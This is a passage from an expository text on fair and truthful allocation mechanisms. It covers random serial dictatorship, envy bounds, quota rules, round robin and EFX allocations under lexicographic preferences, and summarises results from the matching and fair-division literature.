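| a3, a2, a1 | g3 | g1 | g2 |

Agent a1 therefore gets g1 with probability 1/2, g2 with probability 1/6 and g3 with probability 1/3, and a2 has the same chances. Agent a3 gets g2 with probability 2/3 and g3 with probability 1/3. It does better because nobody else ranks g2 first.

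Agents with the same ranking have the same chance of getting each house, a property called *equal treatment of equals*, because each is equally likely to hold any place in the order. Every possible outcome is Pareto optimal. The rule remains truthful because the draw doesn't depend on the reports and no agent can gain by lying under any order, even if it knows the order in advance.

Drawing the order at random removes the protection against groups that lie together. Suppose a1 and a2 rank four houses g1, g2, g3, g4, while a3 and a4 rank them g2, g1, g3, g4. Each agent gets its favourite with probability 5/12, its second choice with probability 1/12, and each of the other two with probability 1/4. If all four lie by moving their second choice to the bottom, a1 and a2 never take g2, and a3 and a4 never take g1. Each agent then gets its favourite with probability 1/2 and still gets g3 and g4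 with probability 1/4 each, so everyone's chances improve. If the agents knew the order, someone would object to the lie. For example, if a2 picks first and a1 second, the lie gets a1 g3 instead of g2. Before the draw, however, a1 is just as likely to pick third, after a3 and a4, and then the lie gets it g1 instead of g3, which is a bigger gain than the loss.

The example also shows that a lottery can be inefficient even when all its outcomes are Pareto optimal. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved in 2001 that, with four or more agents, no truthful rule that treats equals equally can always avoid this. Their alternative, the *probabilistic serial* rule, treats each house as a cake. All agents eat at the same speed, starting with their favourite, and the share of a house that an agent eats becomes its probability of getting that house. In the example, this rule would give all four agents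 the better chances, but agents can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Drawing roles in a cleverer rule

A designer might hope that one of the truthful rules with owners and brokers from the previous section would produce a fairer lottery than a simple queue. Any such rule consists of roles, such as "owner of g2" or "second in the order", and the office can assign agents to these roles at random. *Size versus truthfulness in the House Allocation problem* (Krysta, Manlove and colleagues, 2014) defines the probability of an assignment in the resulting lottery as the share of the n! ways of filling the roles that lead to it.

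Bade (2020), in *Random Serial Dictatorship*, proved that if a rule is truthful, Pareto optimal and non-bossy, assigning its roles to agents uniformly at random gives the same lottery as random serial dictatorship, whatever the agents' rankings.

Top trading cycles has one role for each house. On the three-agent profile, a3 owns g1 in two of the six draws and trades it to whoever owns g2. In two more draws, a3 owns g2 and keeps it. In the last two, a3 owns g3 and has to keep it, because a1 and a2 own the other houses and don't want g3. So a3 gets g2 in four draws out of six, as before, and a1 and a2 get g1 in three draws each. The rule in which one agent is the broker of g1 produces the same assignments just as often.

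Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, and independently Donald Knuth, had already proved the result for top trading cycles. Bade's theorem extends it to every rule with the three properties. Owners and brokers are still useful when an office has a reason to give a particular agent a particular role, such as letting a tenant keep a room. But an office that assigns the roles at random can draw an order of agents at random instead, since the two methods are equivalent.

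The theorem needs Pareto optimality. If the office randomizes the constant rule, which ignores all reports, a3 gets its last choice one time in three. The theorem's conclusion can, however, hold without non-bossiness. In the bossy four-agent rule from the previous section, a1 and a2 pick first, and whether their rankings match determines which of a3 and a4 picks next. If the office draws these roles at random, each draw can be paired with an equally likely one in which the last two agents trade roles. Each pair produces both orders of those agents, so the lottery is the same as random serial dictatorship.

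### When other lotteries exist

Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, determined when truthfulness, equal treatment of equals and Pareto optimal outcomes leave only one possible set of chances for the agents. This happens with up to three agents and any number of houses. It also happens with exactly four agents and four houses, so no bossy rule could have done better there. In every other case, some rules give different chances. Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, had already settled a long-standing question by finding such rules for five or more agents and five or more houses.

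The construction for four agents and three houses starts from a rule in which a1 picks first and the others follow in random order. Ben Zaquen and Holzman change it only when a1, a2 and a3 all have different favourites and a4 prefers a1's favourite to a1's second choice. In that case, the new rule transfers a small probability of getting a1's favourite from a1 to a4, and the same probability of getting a1's second choice from a4 to a1. Agent a1 would like to avoid this exchange but cannot gain by misreporting. If it reports a different favourite, it gets that house instead, and if it reports a different second choice, it receives some chance of a worse house in the exchange. Assigning the four roles at random then restores equal treatment.

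Such rules disprove uniqueness, but they are not obviously fairer, and they give an office little reason to abandon a procedure that applicants understand. Basteck and Ehlers also showed that no truthful rule Pareto dominates random serial dictatorship if, under that rule, each agent's chance of getting a given house is unaffected by how any agent orders the houses they rank below it.

Stronger requirements can make random serial dictatorship unique again. Pycia and Troyan require efficiency, symmetry and *obvious strategyproofness*, a simplicity condition under which the worst result of playing honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. An agent who picks its favourite remaining house when called can easily see that no other choice would be better. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) replaces truthfulness with a version of monotonicity for lotteries.

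### How much envy remains

For many preferences over lotteries, random serial dictatorship is not envy-free before the draw. It can seem envy-free because all agents have the same chance of each place in the order, and no agent can improve its chances by submitting someone else's ranking. Connor and colleagues found the claim that it is envy-free in conversations with other researchers and in a 2023 version of the rule's Wikipedia article.

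Suppose a1 ranks the houses g1, g2, g3, a2 ranks them g2, g1, g3, and a3 ranks them g1, g3, g2. Over the six orders, a1 gets g1 with probability 1/2 and g2 with probability 1/6. Agent a2 gets g2 with probability 5/6, because the only agent competing with it for g2 prefers g1. If a1 likes g1 and g2 almost equally, it would rather have a2's 5/6 chance of getting g2 than its own 2/3 chance of getting g1 or g2. Copying a2's ranking would not help, since a1 would then compete with a2 for g2 and still have a 2/3 chance of getting g1 or g2.

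Whether a1 envies a2 therefore depends on how a1 compares lotteries. Hosseini and Larson (2015), in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems*, assume that agents compare them lexicographically. An agent prefers the lottery that gives it the higher chance of its favourite house. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of getting its second choice, and so on. Under this comparison a1 does not envy a2, because a1 has a 1/2 chance of getting g1 and a2 has no chance of getting it. Hosseini and Larson prove that random serial dictatorship is always envy-free in this sense.

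The proof compares pairs of orders in which two agents, i and j, trade places. If j gets i's favourite house, j must have picked before i, since otherwise i would have taken it. After the trade, i picks from the same houses and takes its favourite. So i is at least as likely as j to get that house. If their chances are equal, j takes the house whenever i would have taken it from the same position. Everyone else then faces the same choices in both orders, and the same argument applies to i's second choice.

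The assumption of lexicographic preferences is much stronger for lotteries than for bundles of goods. An agent with these preferences would choose a 51% chance of its favourite house and a 49% chance of its worst over a 50% chance of each of its top two, but few applicants for a dormitory room would.

Connor and colleagues instead let agents assign a numerical value to each house and compare expected values. They ask how large the ratio can be between an agent's value for another agent's lottery and its value for its own. In the example, if a1 values g3 at zero, the ratio approaches 5/4 as a1's values for g1 and g2 get closer. To see that the ratio can never exceed 2, pair each order in which i picks before j with the order in which they trade places. In the first order, i likes its own house at least as much as the one j gets. It also likes that house at least as much as the one j gets after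 the trade, because j then chooses from the same houses. So over the two orders together, j's houses are worth at most twice as much to i as i's own. A much longer argument shows that the exact limit is √2, or about 1.41, which matches examples that other researchers had already found. The rule is therefore not envy-free, but however many agents there are, none values another's lottery more than about 41% above its own.

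### The cost of removing the envy

An office might want to remove even this envy without knowing how strongly agents feel about different houses. The usual test is *stochastic dominance*. Agent i passes if, for every k, its own lottery gives it at least as high a chance of getting one of its top k houses as anyone else's lottery would. It then has no envy under any values that fit its ranking. In the last example, a1 passes for k = 1 but fails for k = 2, because its own lottery gives it a 2/3 chance of getting one of its top two houses and another agent's would give it 5/6. The lexicographic test stops at k = 1, which is why random serial dictatorship can pass that test and fail stochastic dominance.

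Shende and Purohit (2020), in *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation*, prove that truthful rules without this kind of envy must be inefficient. With three or more agents and as many houses, no such rule can always give every agent their favourite house when all the favourites are different. Every sensible rule described so far gives everyone their first choice in those cases.

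The proof uses one consequence of truthfulness. If an agent swaps two neighbouring houses in its ranking, its chance of every other house must stay the same. For example, if swapping its top two houses lowered its chance of the third, an agent who preferred either of the top two could gain by lying. Suppose a rule meets all the requirements, and consider six profiles:

| Profile | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
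| A | g1, g2, g3 | g2, g1, g3 | g3, g1, g2 |
| B | g1, g2, g3 | g1, g2, g3 | g3, g1, g2 |
| C | g1, g2, g3 | g1, g3, g2 | g3, g1, g2 |
| D | g2, g1, g3 | g1, g3, g2 | g3, g1, g2 |
| E | g1, g2, g3 | g1, g3, g2 | g1, g3, g2 |
| F | g2, g1, g3 | g1, g3, g2 | g1, g3, g2 |

In A, every agent gets its favourite house. In B, a2 has swapped its top two houses, so it still has no chance of g3. Agent a1 has the same ranking as a2, so it has no chance of g3 either, and the two share g1 and g2 equally, each with a 1/2 chance of either house. In C, a2 keeps its 1/2 chance of g1, and a1 must have the same chance or one would envy the other.

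In D, everyone gets their favourite again, so a1 has no chance of g3. It also has no chance of g3 in C, where it has only swapped its top two houses, so it gets g2 there with probability 1/2. Agents a2 and a3 have the same top two houses in C, so to avoid envy they must be equally likely to get g2, their last choice, and each gets it with probability 1/4.

In E, a3 has swapped its top two houses and keeps its 1/4 chance of g2. Agent a2 has the same ranking and the same chance, which leaves a1 with a 1/2 chance of g2. All three agents rank g1 first and must share it equally, so a1 has a 1/3 chance of g1 and a 1/6 chance of g3. In F, a3 has no chance of g2, as in D, and neither does a2, so a1 gets g2 for certain and has no chance of g3. But a1 has only swapped its top two houses since E, so it should still have a 1/6 chance of g3.

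Equal division avoids envy by giving every agent the same chance of every house, but it ignores the rankings. Shende and Purohit improve on it by letting each pair of agents exchange small probabilities based only on their own two rankings. Within this family, a rule is truthful exactly when it is envy-free. But the gains are limited. Basteck and Ehlers, in *Strategy-proof and envy-free random assignment*, consider truthful, envy-free rules that never leave an agent without a house while a house it would accept stays empty. When all n agents have different favourites, such a rule can guarantee each of them its favourite with probability at most 2/n. With ten agents, that is 20%, even though the office could have given everyone their first choice. Most offices would do better to accept the limited envy of random serial dictatorship.

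### Agents who go without a house

Picking in turn can also house fewer agents than possible when agents may refuse some of the houses. Suppose a1 accepts both g1 and g2 but prefers g1, while a2 accepts only g1. If a1 picks first, a2 gets nothing, although the office could have housed both. Krysta and colleagues show that every Pareto optimal assignment houses at least half the maximum number of agents, and that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than half.

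Drawing the order at random improves the guarantee. In expectation, random serial dictatorship houses at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest number of agents that could be housed. Krysta and colleagues state this as an approximation ratio of e/(e − 1), about 1.58. No other way of drawing the order gives a better guarantee.

In the worst case, there are n agents, and the ith agent accepts only g1 to gi and ranks them in that order. The office could house everyone by giving gi to the ith agent. But n − k + 1 agents accept gk, and random serial dictatorship gives each of them the same chance of getting it, at most 1/(n − k + 1). The ith agent's chance of getting any house is therefore at most 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − i + 1), which is small for agents who accept few houses. Capping each of these limits at 1 and adding them up shows that, when n is large, the rule houses at most about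 63% of the agents on average.

By Bade's theorem, randomizing the roles of any other truthful, Pareto optimal and non-bossy rule gives the same result. A lottery over bossy rules could do only slightly better, if at all. With three agents, a total of 13 agents get houses across the six orders in this worst case, out of a possible 18. Krysta and colleagues prove that no lottery over truthful and Pareto optimal rules can guarantee more than 13/18, or about 72%. They left open whether any can guarantee more than 63%.

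Random serial dictatorship can also leave a house empty in some draws while an agent who would accept it gets nothing in others. Suppose a1 accepts g1 and then g3, a2 accepts g2 and then g3, and a3 and a4 both accept g2 and then g1. House g3 stays empty if a1 and a2 both pick before the others, which happens with probability 1/6. Agent a1 also gets nothing with probability 1/6, for instance when a3 and a4 pick first and a1 picks last. Basteck and Ehlers (2026) prove in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* that every truthful rule with equal treatment of equals and Pareto optimal outcomes wastes at least this much on some profile. With four agents or three houses, random serial dictatorship never wastes more.

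## Choosing a truthful rule when agents can get several goods

An executor dividing an estate can adapt a serial dictatorship by letting each heir take a set number of items, instead of one, when called. A *quota rule* fixes an order of the agents and a number of goods for each agent, called its quota. Each agent in turn takes its favourite bundle of that size from the remaining goods. Quotas can differ, and some can be zero. If they add up to less than the number of goods, the remaining goods are left unassigned.

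In the usual profile, a1 and a2 rank the goods g1, g2, g3, and a3 ranks them g2, g3, g1. If a1 picks two goods and a3 then picks one, a1 gets g1 and g2, a3 gets g3, and a2 gets nothing. If a1 instead picks one good and a3 then picks two, a1 gets g1 and a3 gets its two favourites, g2 and g3.

Quota rules are truthful, non-bossy and neutral for the same reasons as serial dictatorships. An agent still picks only once, and its report does not affect its quota.

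A designer can also use quotas to compensate agents who pick late, by letting them take more goods. Hosseini and Larson (2019) suggest this in *Multiple Assignment Problems under Lexicographic Preferences*, and mention setting quotas by seniority. The designer can also draw the picking order at random. The rule then remains truthful, and it is envy-free for any quotas if agents compare lotteries lexicographically.

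### Taking turns

Letting agents take turns seems fairer than letting one of them take several goods at once. In *round robin*, the agents pick one good each and then start again in the same order. In a *draft*, the order reverses after every round. Both methods have the weakness described earlier, that an agent can gain by waiting to take a good that others rank low. Suppose a1 ranks four goods in the order g1, g2, g3, g4, and a2 ranks them g2, g3, g4, g1. If both are honest and a1 goes first, a1 gets g1 and g3 under round robin, and g1 and g4 under the draft. If a1 instead reports g2 as its first choice and g1 as its second, it takes g2 first and still gets g1 later under either method.

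Hosseini and Larson prove that no rule is truthful, non-bossy and efficient if some agent picks both before and after another. If the sequence of turns is fixed, such a rule is non-bossy but not truthful. It is non-bossy because, if an agent changes its report but gets the same bundle, the others never take anything from that bundle. They pick as if those goods did not exist, so they get the same goods as before. Hosseini and colleagues show that the rule is also Pareto optimal under lexicographic preferences.

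Hosseini and Larson cite research showing that students heavily manipulated the draft used to allocate courses at Harvard. With two agents, finding the best lie is easy if preferences are additive or lexicographic, but it can be NP-complete if the value of a good depends on which others the agent gets.

### Which quotas are efficient

Truthfulness, non-bossiness and neutrality together guarantee Pareto optimality when each agent gets one house, but only for some kinds of preferences when agents can get several goods. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, give an example with *additive* values, where a bundle is worth the sum of its goods. Agent a1 values three goods at 11, 10 and 10, and a2 values them at 10, 1 and 1. If a1 picks one good and a2 gets the other two, a1 takes the first good, worth 11, and a2 gets a bundle worth 2. Both would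 gain by swapping bundles, which would give a1 a value of 20 and a2 a value of 10.

This cannot happen under lexicographic preferences, because a1 would never give up its favourite good for two lesser ones. Under these preferences, every quota rule that hands out all the goods is Pareto optimal. The first agent prefers each good it took to everything it left behind, so no combination of the remaining goods could make up for losing one. The second agent could be compensated for a loss only with goods the first agent took, which the first agent will not give up. The same reasoning applies to each later agent, so any reallocation would make someone worse off.

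Most earlier work required Pareto optimality separately, and its results depended on which preferences it allowed. *Strategyproof multiple assignment using quotas* (Pápai, 2000) studied two classes of preferences. Under *quantity-monotonic* preferences, where agents prefer any larger bundle to any smaller one, the truthful, non-bossy, neutral and Pareto optimal rules are exactly the quota rules. Any quotas that cover all the goods are efficient. An improvement would have to leave every agent with at least as many goods as before, so everyone would keep the same number, and the first agent already has its favourite bundle of that size.

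*Monotonic* preferences require only that an agent prefer a bundle to any part of it. Under such preferences, a rule is Pareto optimal only if it hands out all the goods and lets every agent except the first pick at most one. If a later agent picked two goods, an earlier one might want to exchange one of its goods for both, as in the example with values. Quotas of 7, 1, 1 and 1 avoid this because each of the last three agents must keep at least one good to be no worse off. The first agent therefore cannot get more than seven goods, and it already has its favourite seven.

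An executor who wants efficiency for all monotonic preferences must therefore let one heir both choose first and take the most items. If four heirs share ten nearly identical items, the first heir gets seven and the others get one each. Babaioff and Manaker Morag consider this very unfair, so they look for rules that need not be efficient.

Other researchers changed the preferences or fixed the quotas. *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (Pápai, 2001) allows any strict ranking of bundles, so an agent might want two goods only as a pair or not want some goods at all. It drops neutrality and assumes only that every allocation is the outcome for some preference profile. The truthful and non-bossy rules are then exactly the sequential dictatorships, in which each agent in turn takes whatever it likes from the remaining goods, without a quota. If the first agent wants everything,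 nobody else gets anything. The working-paper version, *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments* (Pápai, 2001), adds that only bossy rules can avoid such a dictatorship.

In 2003 Lars Ehlers and Bettina Klaus reached essentially the same conclusion for a narrower class of preferences, in which replacing a good with a better one, or adding a good the agent wants, always improves a bundle. They also showed that only serial dictatorships remain if a change in the available goods must help everyone or hurt everyone.

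John Hatfield assumed in 2009 that every agent must receive the same fixed number of goods, and that replacing a good with a better one always improves a bundle. The truthful, non-bossy and efficient rules are then sequential dictatorships with that quota. If the rule must also be neutral, only serial dictatorships remain. An allocation is efficient here if no other allocation with the same quotas is better for someone and worse for no one. Hatfield's result doesn't contradict Pápai's, because the fixed quotas rule out the trades of one good for two that would otherwise make equal quotas inefficient.

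Hosseini and Larson allowed quotas to differ but assumed lexicographic preferences. They proved that a rule is truthful, non-bossy, neutral and efficient if and only if it is a quota rule. Their definition of efficiency compares an allocation only with others that hand out the same number of goods, so it is equivalent to Pareto optimality when the rule hands out every good.

### Giving up neutrality

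If the rule need not be neutral, it can also be a sequential dictatorship with quotas. The picking order may depend on which goods an agent took, but not on how it ranked them. Hosseini and Larson point out that otherwise an agent who takes two goods could swap them in its ranking, keep both, and still change who picks next, which would make the rule bossy.

In the longer version of their paper, Hosseini and Larson state that for lexicographic preferences the truthful, non-bossy and efficient rules are exactly the sequential dictatorships with quotas. This cannot be true for all quotas. Suppose a1 starts with g1 and a2 with g2, and they swap only if both want to. This rule, top trading cycles for two agents, has all three properties. But if both agents prefer the same good, its initial owner keeps it, so neither agent always picks first and the rule is not a sequential dictatorship.

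Taking turns can be truthful if the rule doesn't have to be neutral. *Booster Draft Mechanism for Multi-Object Assignment* (Caspari, 2020) describes a rule in which agents draw from separate sets of goods that the designer fixes in advance. For example, a1 could choose between g1 and g2 and leave the other to a2, who then chooses between g3 and g4 and leaves the other to a1. Waiting for a good no longer helps, because each agent draws only once from each set. But the result may not be Pareto optimal. If a1 ranks the goods g1, g2, g3, g4 and a2 ranks them g3, g4, g1, g2, then a1 gets g1 and g4, a2 gets g3 and g2, and both would gain by trading g4 for g2.

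### The three properties without efficiency

Babaioff and Manaker Morag proved that a deterministic rule is truthful, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a quota rule. This holds for any number of agents and goods, even if the rule may leave goods unassigned. The theorem covers every class of strict, monotonic preferences over bundles that contains all lexicographic preferences and is *closed under permutations*, meaning that renaming the goods in one of its preferences always gives another preference in the class.

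A class of preferences that includes the lexicographic ones can consist of those alone, of all preferences that come from additive values without ties, or of all strict monotonic preferences. Quantity-monotonic preferences exclude lexicographic ones when there are three or more goods. A proof for one class doesn't settle the others, because agents can misreport in more ways in a larger class, so a rule that is truthful for a small class may not be truthful for a larger one.

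With three agents, three goods and lexicographic preferences, the number of rules that hand out every good has 310 digits. Only 21 of these rules are truthful, non-bossy and neutral. Allowing rules to leave goods unassigned adds 13 more. A quota rule can discard only what remains after the last agent has picked, so a designer cannot freely discard a good that causes envy to make the outcome fairer.

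Each of the three properties is necessary. As with one house each, a rule could give agents their worst remaining goods if it didn't have to be truthful, or ignore the reports if it didn't have to be neutral. Without non-bossiness, the rule could let a1 pick first and then fill everyone else's quota according to a1's ranking. No agent could gain by lying, but a1 could change what the others get by reordering goods it does not receive.

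### From lexicographic preferences to all the others

The proof begins with lexicographic preferences and rules that hand out every good. It relies on the same monotonicity property as the proof for agents who each get one house, applied to bundles. This means the outcome stays the same when agents change their preferences, as long as no bundle an agent ranked below their own moves above it.

The first step is to show that these rules are Pareto optimal. Suppose a1 holds x, a2 holds y, and both would gain by swapping x and y. Let a1 and a2 each rank the rest of their own bundle first, then the good they want, then the good they would give up, then everything else. Let every other agent rank their own bundle first. By monotonicity, the outcome does not change.

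If we exchange the names x and y throughout these rankings, then by neutrality a1 must get y and a2 must get x, although each now ranks the other's good one place above its own. If each then moves the good it received up one place, it must keep that good by monotonicity. But a1 and a2 now have the same rankings as before we exchanged the names, when a1 held x and a2 held y. The rule cannot give both outcomes, so no such swap can exist. Longer cycles of trades lead to the same contradiction. Under lexicographic preferences, any allocation that is not Pareto optimal allows a cycle in which each agent gives up one good for a better one.

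Next, suppose everyone has the same ranking. The proof shows that each agent must receive a block of neighbouring goods, which rules out taking turns. With two agents and three goods, suppose instead that a1 gets g1 and g3, while a2 gets g2. The argument changes the rankings step by step:

| Step | a1's ranking | a2's ranking | a1 gets | a2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1, g2, g3 | g1, g2, g3 | g1, g3 | g2 |
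| 2 | g1, g3, g2 | g1, g3, g2 | g1, g2 | g3 |
| 3 | g2, g1, g3 | g1, g3, g2 | g1, g2 | g3 |
| 4 | g2, g1, g3 | g1, g2, g3 | at least g1, g2 | at most g3 |

Step 2 follows from neutrality, because it only exchanges the names g2 and g3. Step 3 follows from monotonicity, because a1 moves the two goods it holds to the top. In step 4, a2 cannot get g1, because it could then have lied in step 3 to get it. It cannot get g2 either, because a1 would then hold g1 without g2, and both agents would gain by swapping those goods. So a1 gets at least g1 and g2. But then a1 would gain by lying in step 1 and ranking g2 first, since this would get it g2 instead of g3, so the rule is not truthful.

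The blocks determine an order of the agents and a quota for each. By neutrality, the order and quotas are the same whichever ranking the agents share. The argument from the one-house proof then extends this result to profiles where the agents' rankings differ.

A rule could still behave differently when preferences are not lexicographic. To exclude this possibility, Babaioff and Manaker Morag adapt two ideas from earlier work on two agents. An agent *strongly desires* a set S if it would always rather have one more good from S than all the goods outside S. For example, an agent that values four goods at 10, 9, 2 and 1 strongly desires the first two, because each is worth more than the last two together. It doesn't strongly desire the first good alone, because the other three are together worth 12. An agent with lexicographic preferences strongly desires its top good, its top two goods, its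 top three, and so on.

An agent *controls* S if it gets all of S whenever it strongly desires S, whatever the others report. By the *Control Lemma*, an agent controls S if it gets all of S in even one profile where everyone strongly desires S.

The proof replaces each agent's preferences in that profile with lexicographic ones that rank the goods in S first and the rest of the agent's own bundle next. By monotonicity, the outcome stays the same, and for lexicographic preferences the rule is a quota rule. Everyone wants the goods in S most, so the agent who gets them all must pick first and have a quota large enough for all of S. For any other profile in which this agent strongly desires S, the proof again switches to suitable lexicographic preferences without changing the outcome. The agent still picks first and takes all of S, so it must have received S in the original profile.

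The agent who picks first under lexicographic preferences therefore controls every set no larger than its quota. By monotonicity, it also always receives exactly its quota. If an honest report failed to get the agent its favourite bundle of that size, the agent could get that bundle by falsely reporting that it strongly desires it. Since the rule is truthful, lying can't help, so the agent must get its favourite bundle whenever it reports honestly. The rule that divides the remaining goods among the other agents is also truthful, non-bossy and neutral, so the same argument applies to each later agent in turn.

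For rules that leave goods unassigned, the proof adds a dummy agent who receives all the leftovers. The extended rule assigns every good, so the theorem already covers it. The dummy agent's report never affects the bundle it receives, so it must come last in the picking order, and removing it leaves a quota rule for the real agents.

With three or more agents, the Control Lemma needs the rule to be truthful, neutral and non-bossy. One truthful and neutral but bossy rule gives a1 nothing, gives a1's favourite good to a2, and gives everything else to a3. If everyone wants g1 most, a2 gets it but does not control it, because a3 would get g1 if a1 named another favourite. A rule that lacks only neutrality lets a1 pick any good except g1. If a1 picks g2, a2 picks one good next and a3 gets the rest; otherwise a3 picks one good next and a2 gets the rest. When everyone wants g1 most, a1's second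 choice determines who gets it. An untruthful rule for two agents and two goods could give both goods to a1 if the reports match and both to a2 if they differ. When both agents rank the same good first, a1 gets it, but a2 can take it away by changing its report.

### Fairness with additive values

When there are no ties between bundles, a truthful and non-bossy rule can depend only on how agents rank the bundles. A designer therefore can't make the allocation fairer by also asking agents with additive values how much each good is worth to them. Suppose an agent changes its reported values but not its ranking of bundles. If this changed the bundle it received, it would prefer one of the two bundles under both reports, and it could gain by lying when its true values led to the other. So the agent keeps its bundle, and by non-bossiness everyone else keeps theirs. If the rule is also neutral,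 it must be a quota rule.

Under additive values an agent's maximin share is a number, so a rule can guarantee a fraction of it. Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that with n agents and m goods, where m is at least n + 2, no truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule can guarantee every agent more than the fraction

1/⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋

of its maximin share, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With five agents and 1,000 goods, this is 1/498.

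The best quota rule lets every agent except the last pick one good and gives the last agent the rest. Other quotas provide no useful guarantee. An agent with a quota of zero gets nothing. If the agents before the last one pick n or more goods between them, they may take the only n goods the last agent values, leaving it with none of them even though its maximin share is one.

Under the best quotas, the last agent always gets its full maximin share. The other agents take only n − 1 goods, so if the last agent divides the goods into n bundles, at least one bundle remains complete. The agent just before it can fall far short of its share. Suppose this agent values n − 2 goods very highly and the other m − n + 2 goods at about 1 each. It could put each high-value good in its own bundle and divide the rest between two more bundles, so its maximin share is about ⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋. But the agents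 ahead of it may take all the high-value goods and leave it with one good worth about 1.

Untruthful rules can guarantee agents a much larger fraction of their maximin share. Babaioff and Manaker Morag cite a simple greedy method that is non-bossy and neutral and, if reports are honest, guarantees each agent at least half of their maximin share. The best known guarantee is slightly more than three quarters.

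EF1 is even more restrictive, because a truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule that satisfies it can hand out at most n + 1 goods, one to each of the n agents and a second to the last. If an earlier agent picks two goods, these may be the only ones the last agent values, so removing one does not end the last agent's envy. If the last agent picks three nearly identical goods, an agent with only one will still be envious after one of the three is removed. With five agents and 1,000 goods, the rule would discard at least 994. Round robin hands out every good and always satisfies EF1 for the reported values. Under lexicographic preferences, the last agent can take all the leftover goods without violating even EFX.

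These limits are a strong argument against requiring all three properties when many small goods can add up to something valuable. An executor with 1,000 items of similar value would do better with round robin, even though some heirs may lie. Babaioff and Manaker Morag cite research showing that round robin has a Nash equilibrium whose outcome satisfies EF1. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own report. But heirs may not find that equilibrium, and with a truthful rule they would not need to predict each other's reports.

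### Two agents without neutrality

*Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2017) had already characterized all truthful rules that divide every good between two agents with additive values. Every such rule combines two parts, *picking* and *exchange*. These rules are automatically non-bossy, because one agent's bundle determines the other's.

In the picking part, the designer reserves some goods for each agent to choose from and offers that agent a fixed list of bundles. In one example, the first agent chooses {g1, g2}, {g2, g3} or {g4}, and the second agent gets the rest of these four goods. The second agent then chooses between g5 and g6, and the first gets the other. Neither agent can influence which bundles the rule offers it, so lying does not help. In the exchange part, each agent starts with certain bundles and can swap them for certain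 bundles of the other agent if both prefer the swap. Among these rules, the only neutral ones are those in which one agent picks a fixed number of goods and the other gets the rest.

Amanatidis and colleagues introduced the idea of control and proved that under any truthful rule of this kind, every good has an agent who controls it. They also showed that several standards of fairness require that no agent control two goods. For example, if a1 controls both g1 and g2, a2 may care about only those two goods and get neither, although its maximin share is the value of one of them. They used this condition to derive the best possible guarantees for several standards, including the maximin share and EF1. Rules that use only the agents' rankings of the goods achieve these guarantees, so with two agents, reporting values doesn't improve them. Truthful rules cannot approximate envy-freeness.

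These results do not extend directly to more than two agents, or to rules that may discard goods. A rule that lets each of two agents pick one good and discards the rest is truthful and satisfies EF1. Amanatidis and colleagues found that the set of truthful rules is much richer with more than two agents, and that control no longer describes it fully. Babaioff and Manaker Morag leave open how fair a truthful rule can be for three or more agents if it is non-bossy but not neutral, or neutral but bossy.

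## Making a truthful rule fair up to any good

An executor who wants a truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule must use a quota rule, but can still choose the quotas. With additive values, no choice is very fair, because many small goods can add up to something valuable. Under lexicographic preferences, no number of lesser goods can outweigh a better one. Hosseini and colleagues found that, in this case, one choice of quotas satisfies even EFX while allocating every good.

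### The one-good test

Under lexicographic preferences, an allocation is EFX if and only if every envied agent holds exactly one good. Two agents' bundles never overlap, so an agent comparing them prefers the one containing the good it ranks highest. Agent a1 therefore envies a2 exactly when a2 holds some good that a1 ranks above everything in its own bundle. EFX requires this envy to disappear whichever good is removed from a2's bundle. If a2 holds only that good, removing it leaves nothing to envy. If a2 also holds a second good, removing the second one leaves a1 still envious of the first, so EFX fails.

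An agent with no goods envies everyone who has any. Under EFX, nobody else could then hold more than one good, so the n agents would hold at most n − 1 goods in total. If there are at least as many goods as agents, every agent must therefore get something.

Consider three agents and five goods:

- a1 ranks g1, g2, g3, g4, g5
- a2 ranks g1, g2, g3, g4, g5
- a3 ranks g3, g5, g1, g2, g4

Since a1 and a2 both rank g1 first, at least one of them envies whoever holds it, so that agent can hold nothing else. Checking the other goods in the same way reduces the 243 possible allocations to eight. In all eight, one of a1 and a2 holds only g1, the other holds g2, and a3 holds g3. Goods g4 and g5 can each go to either of the agents without g1.

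Two of the eight allocations are inefficient because they give g4 to a3 and g5 to the agent who holds g2, and those two agents would gain by trading. The other six are Pareto optimal.

### One round of picks, then the leftovers

Hosseini and colleagues give a fast method for finding allocations that are both EFX and Pareto optimal. It has two phases:

1. Each agent picks one good, in a fixed order.
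2. The agents whom nobody envies after the first phase pick the remaining goods. They can do so in any sequence, and one agent may pick several times.

The last agent in the order can always take part in the second phase, because every other agent chose a good it preferred to the one the last agent received.

With the order a1, a2, a3, the agents first take g1, g2 and g3. Agent a2 envies a1, but nobody envies a2 or a3, so these two pick from g4 and g5. If each picks once, a2 takes g4 and a3 takes g5, whichever goes first. If one of them picks twice, that agent gets both. These cases give three of the six allocations, and putting a2 ahead of a1 gives the other three.

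The result is always EFX because the second phase doesn't change who envies whom. All the leftover goods were available when each agent made its first pick, so every agent prefers that pick to any leftover good. An agent who was envied in the first phase receives nothing more, so it still holds only one good.

The rule is also Pareto optimal, for the same reason a quota rule is. Only goods taken earlier could make up for losing a pick.

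The method can also produce every allocation with both properties, though this is less obvious. Start from any such allocation. Some agent must hold its favourite good, since otherwise a loop of agents could all gain by trading, as in the case where each agent gets one house. That agent picks first. Set its favourite good aside and repeat the argument with the remaining goods. This turns the allocation into a sequence of picks, but some agents may pick twice before others have picked at all.

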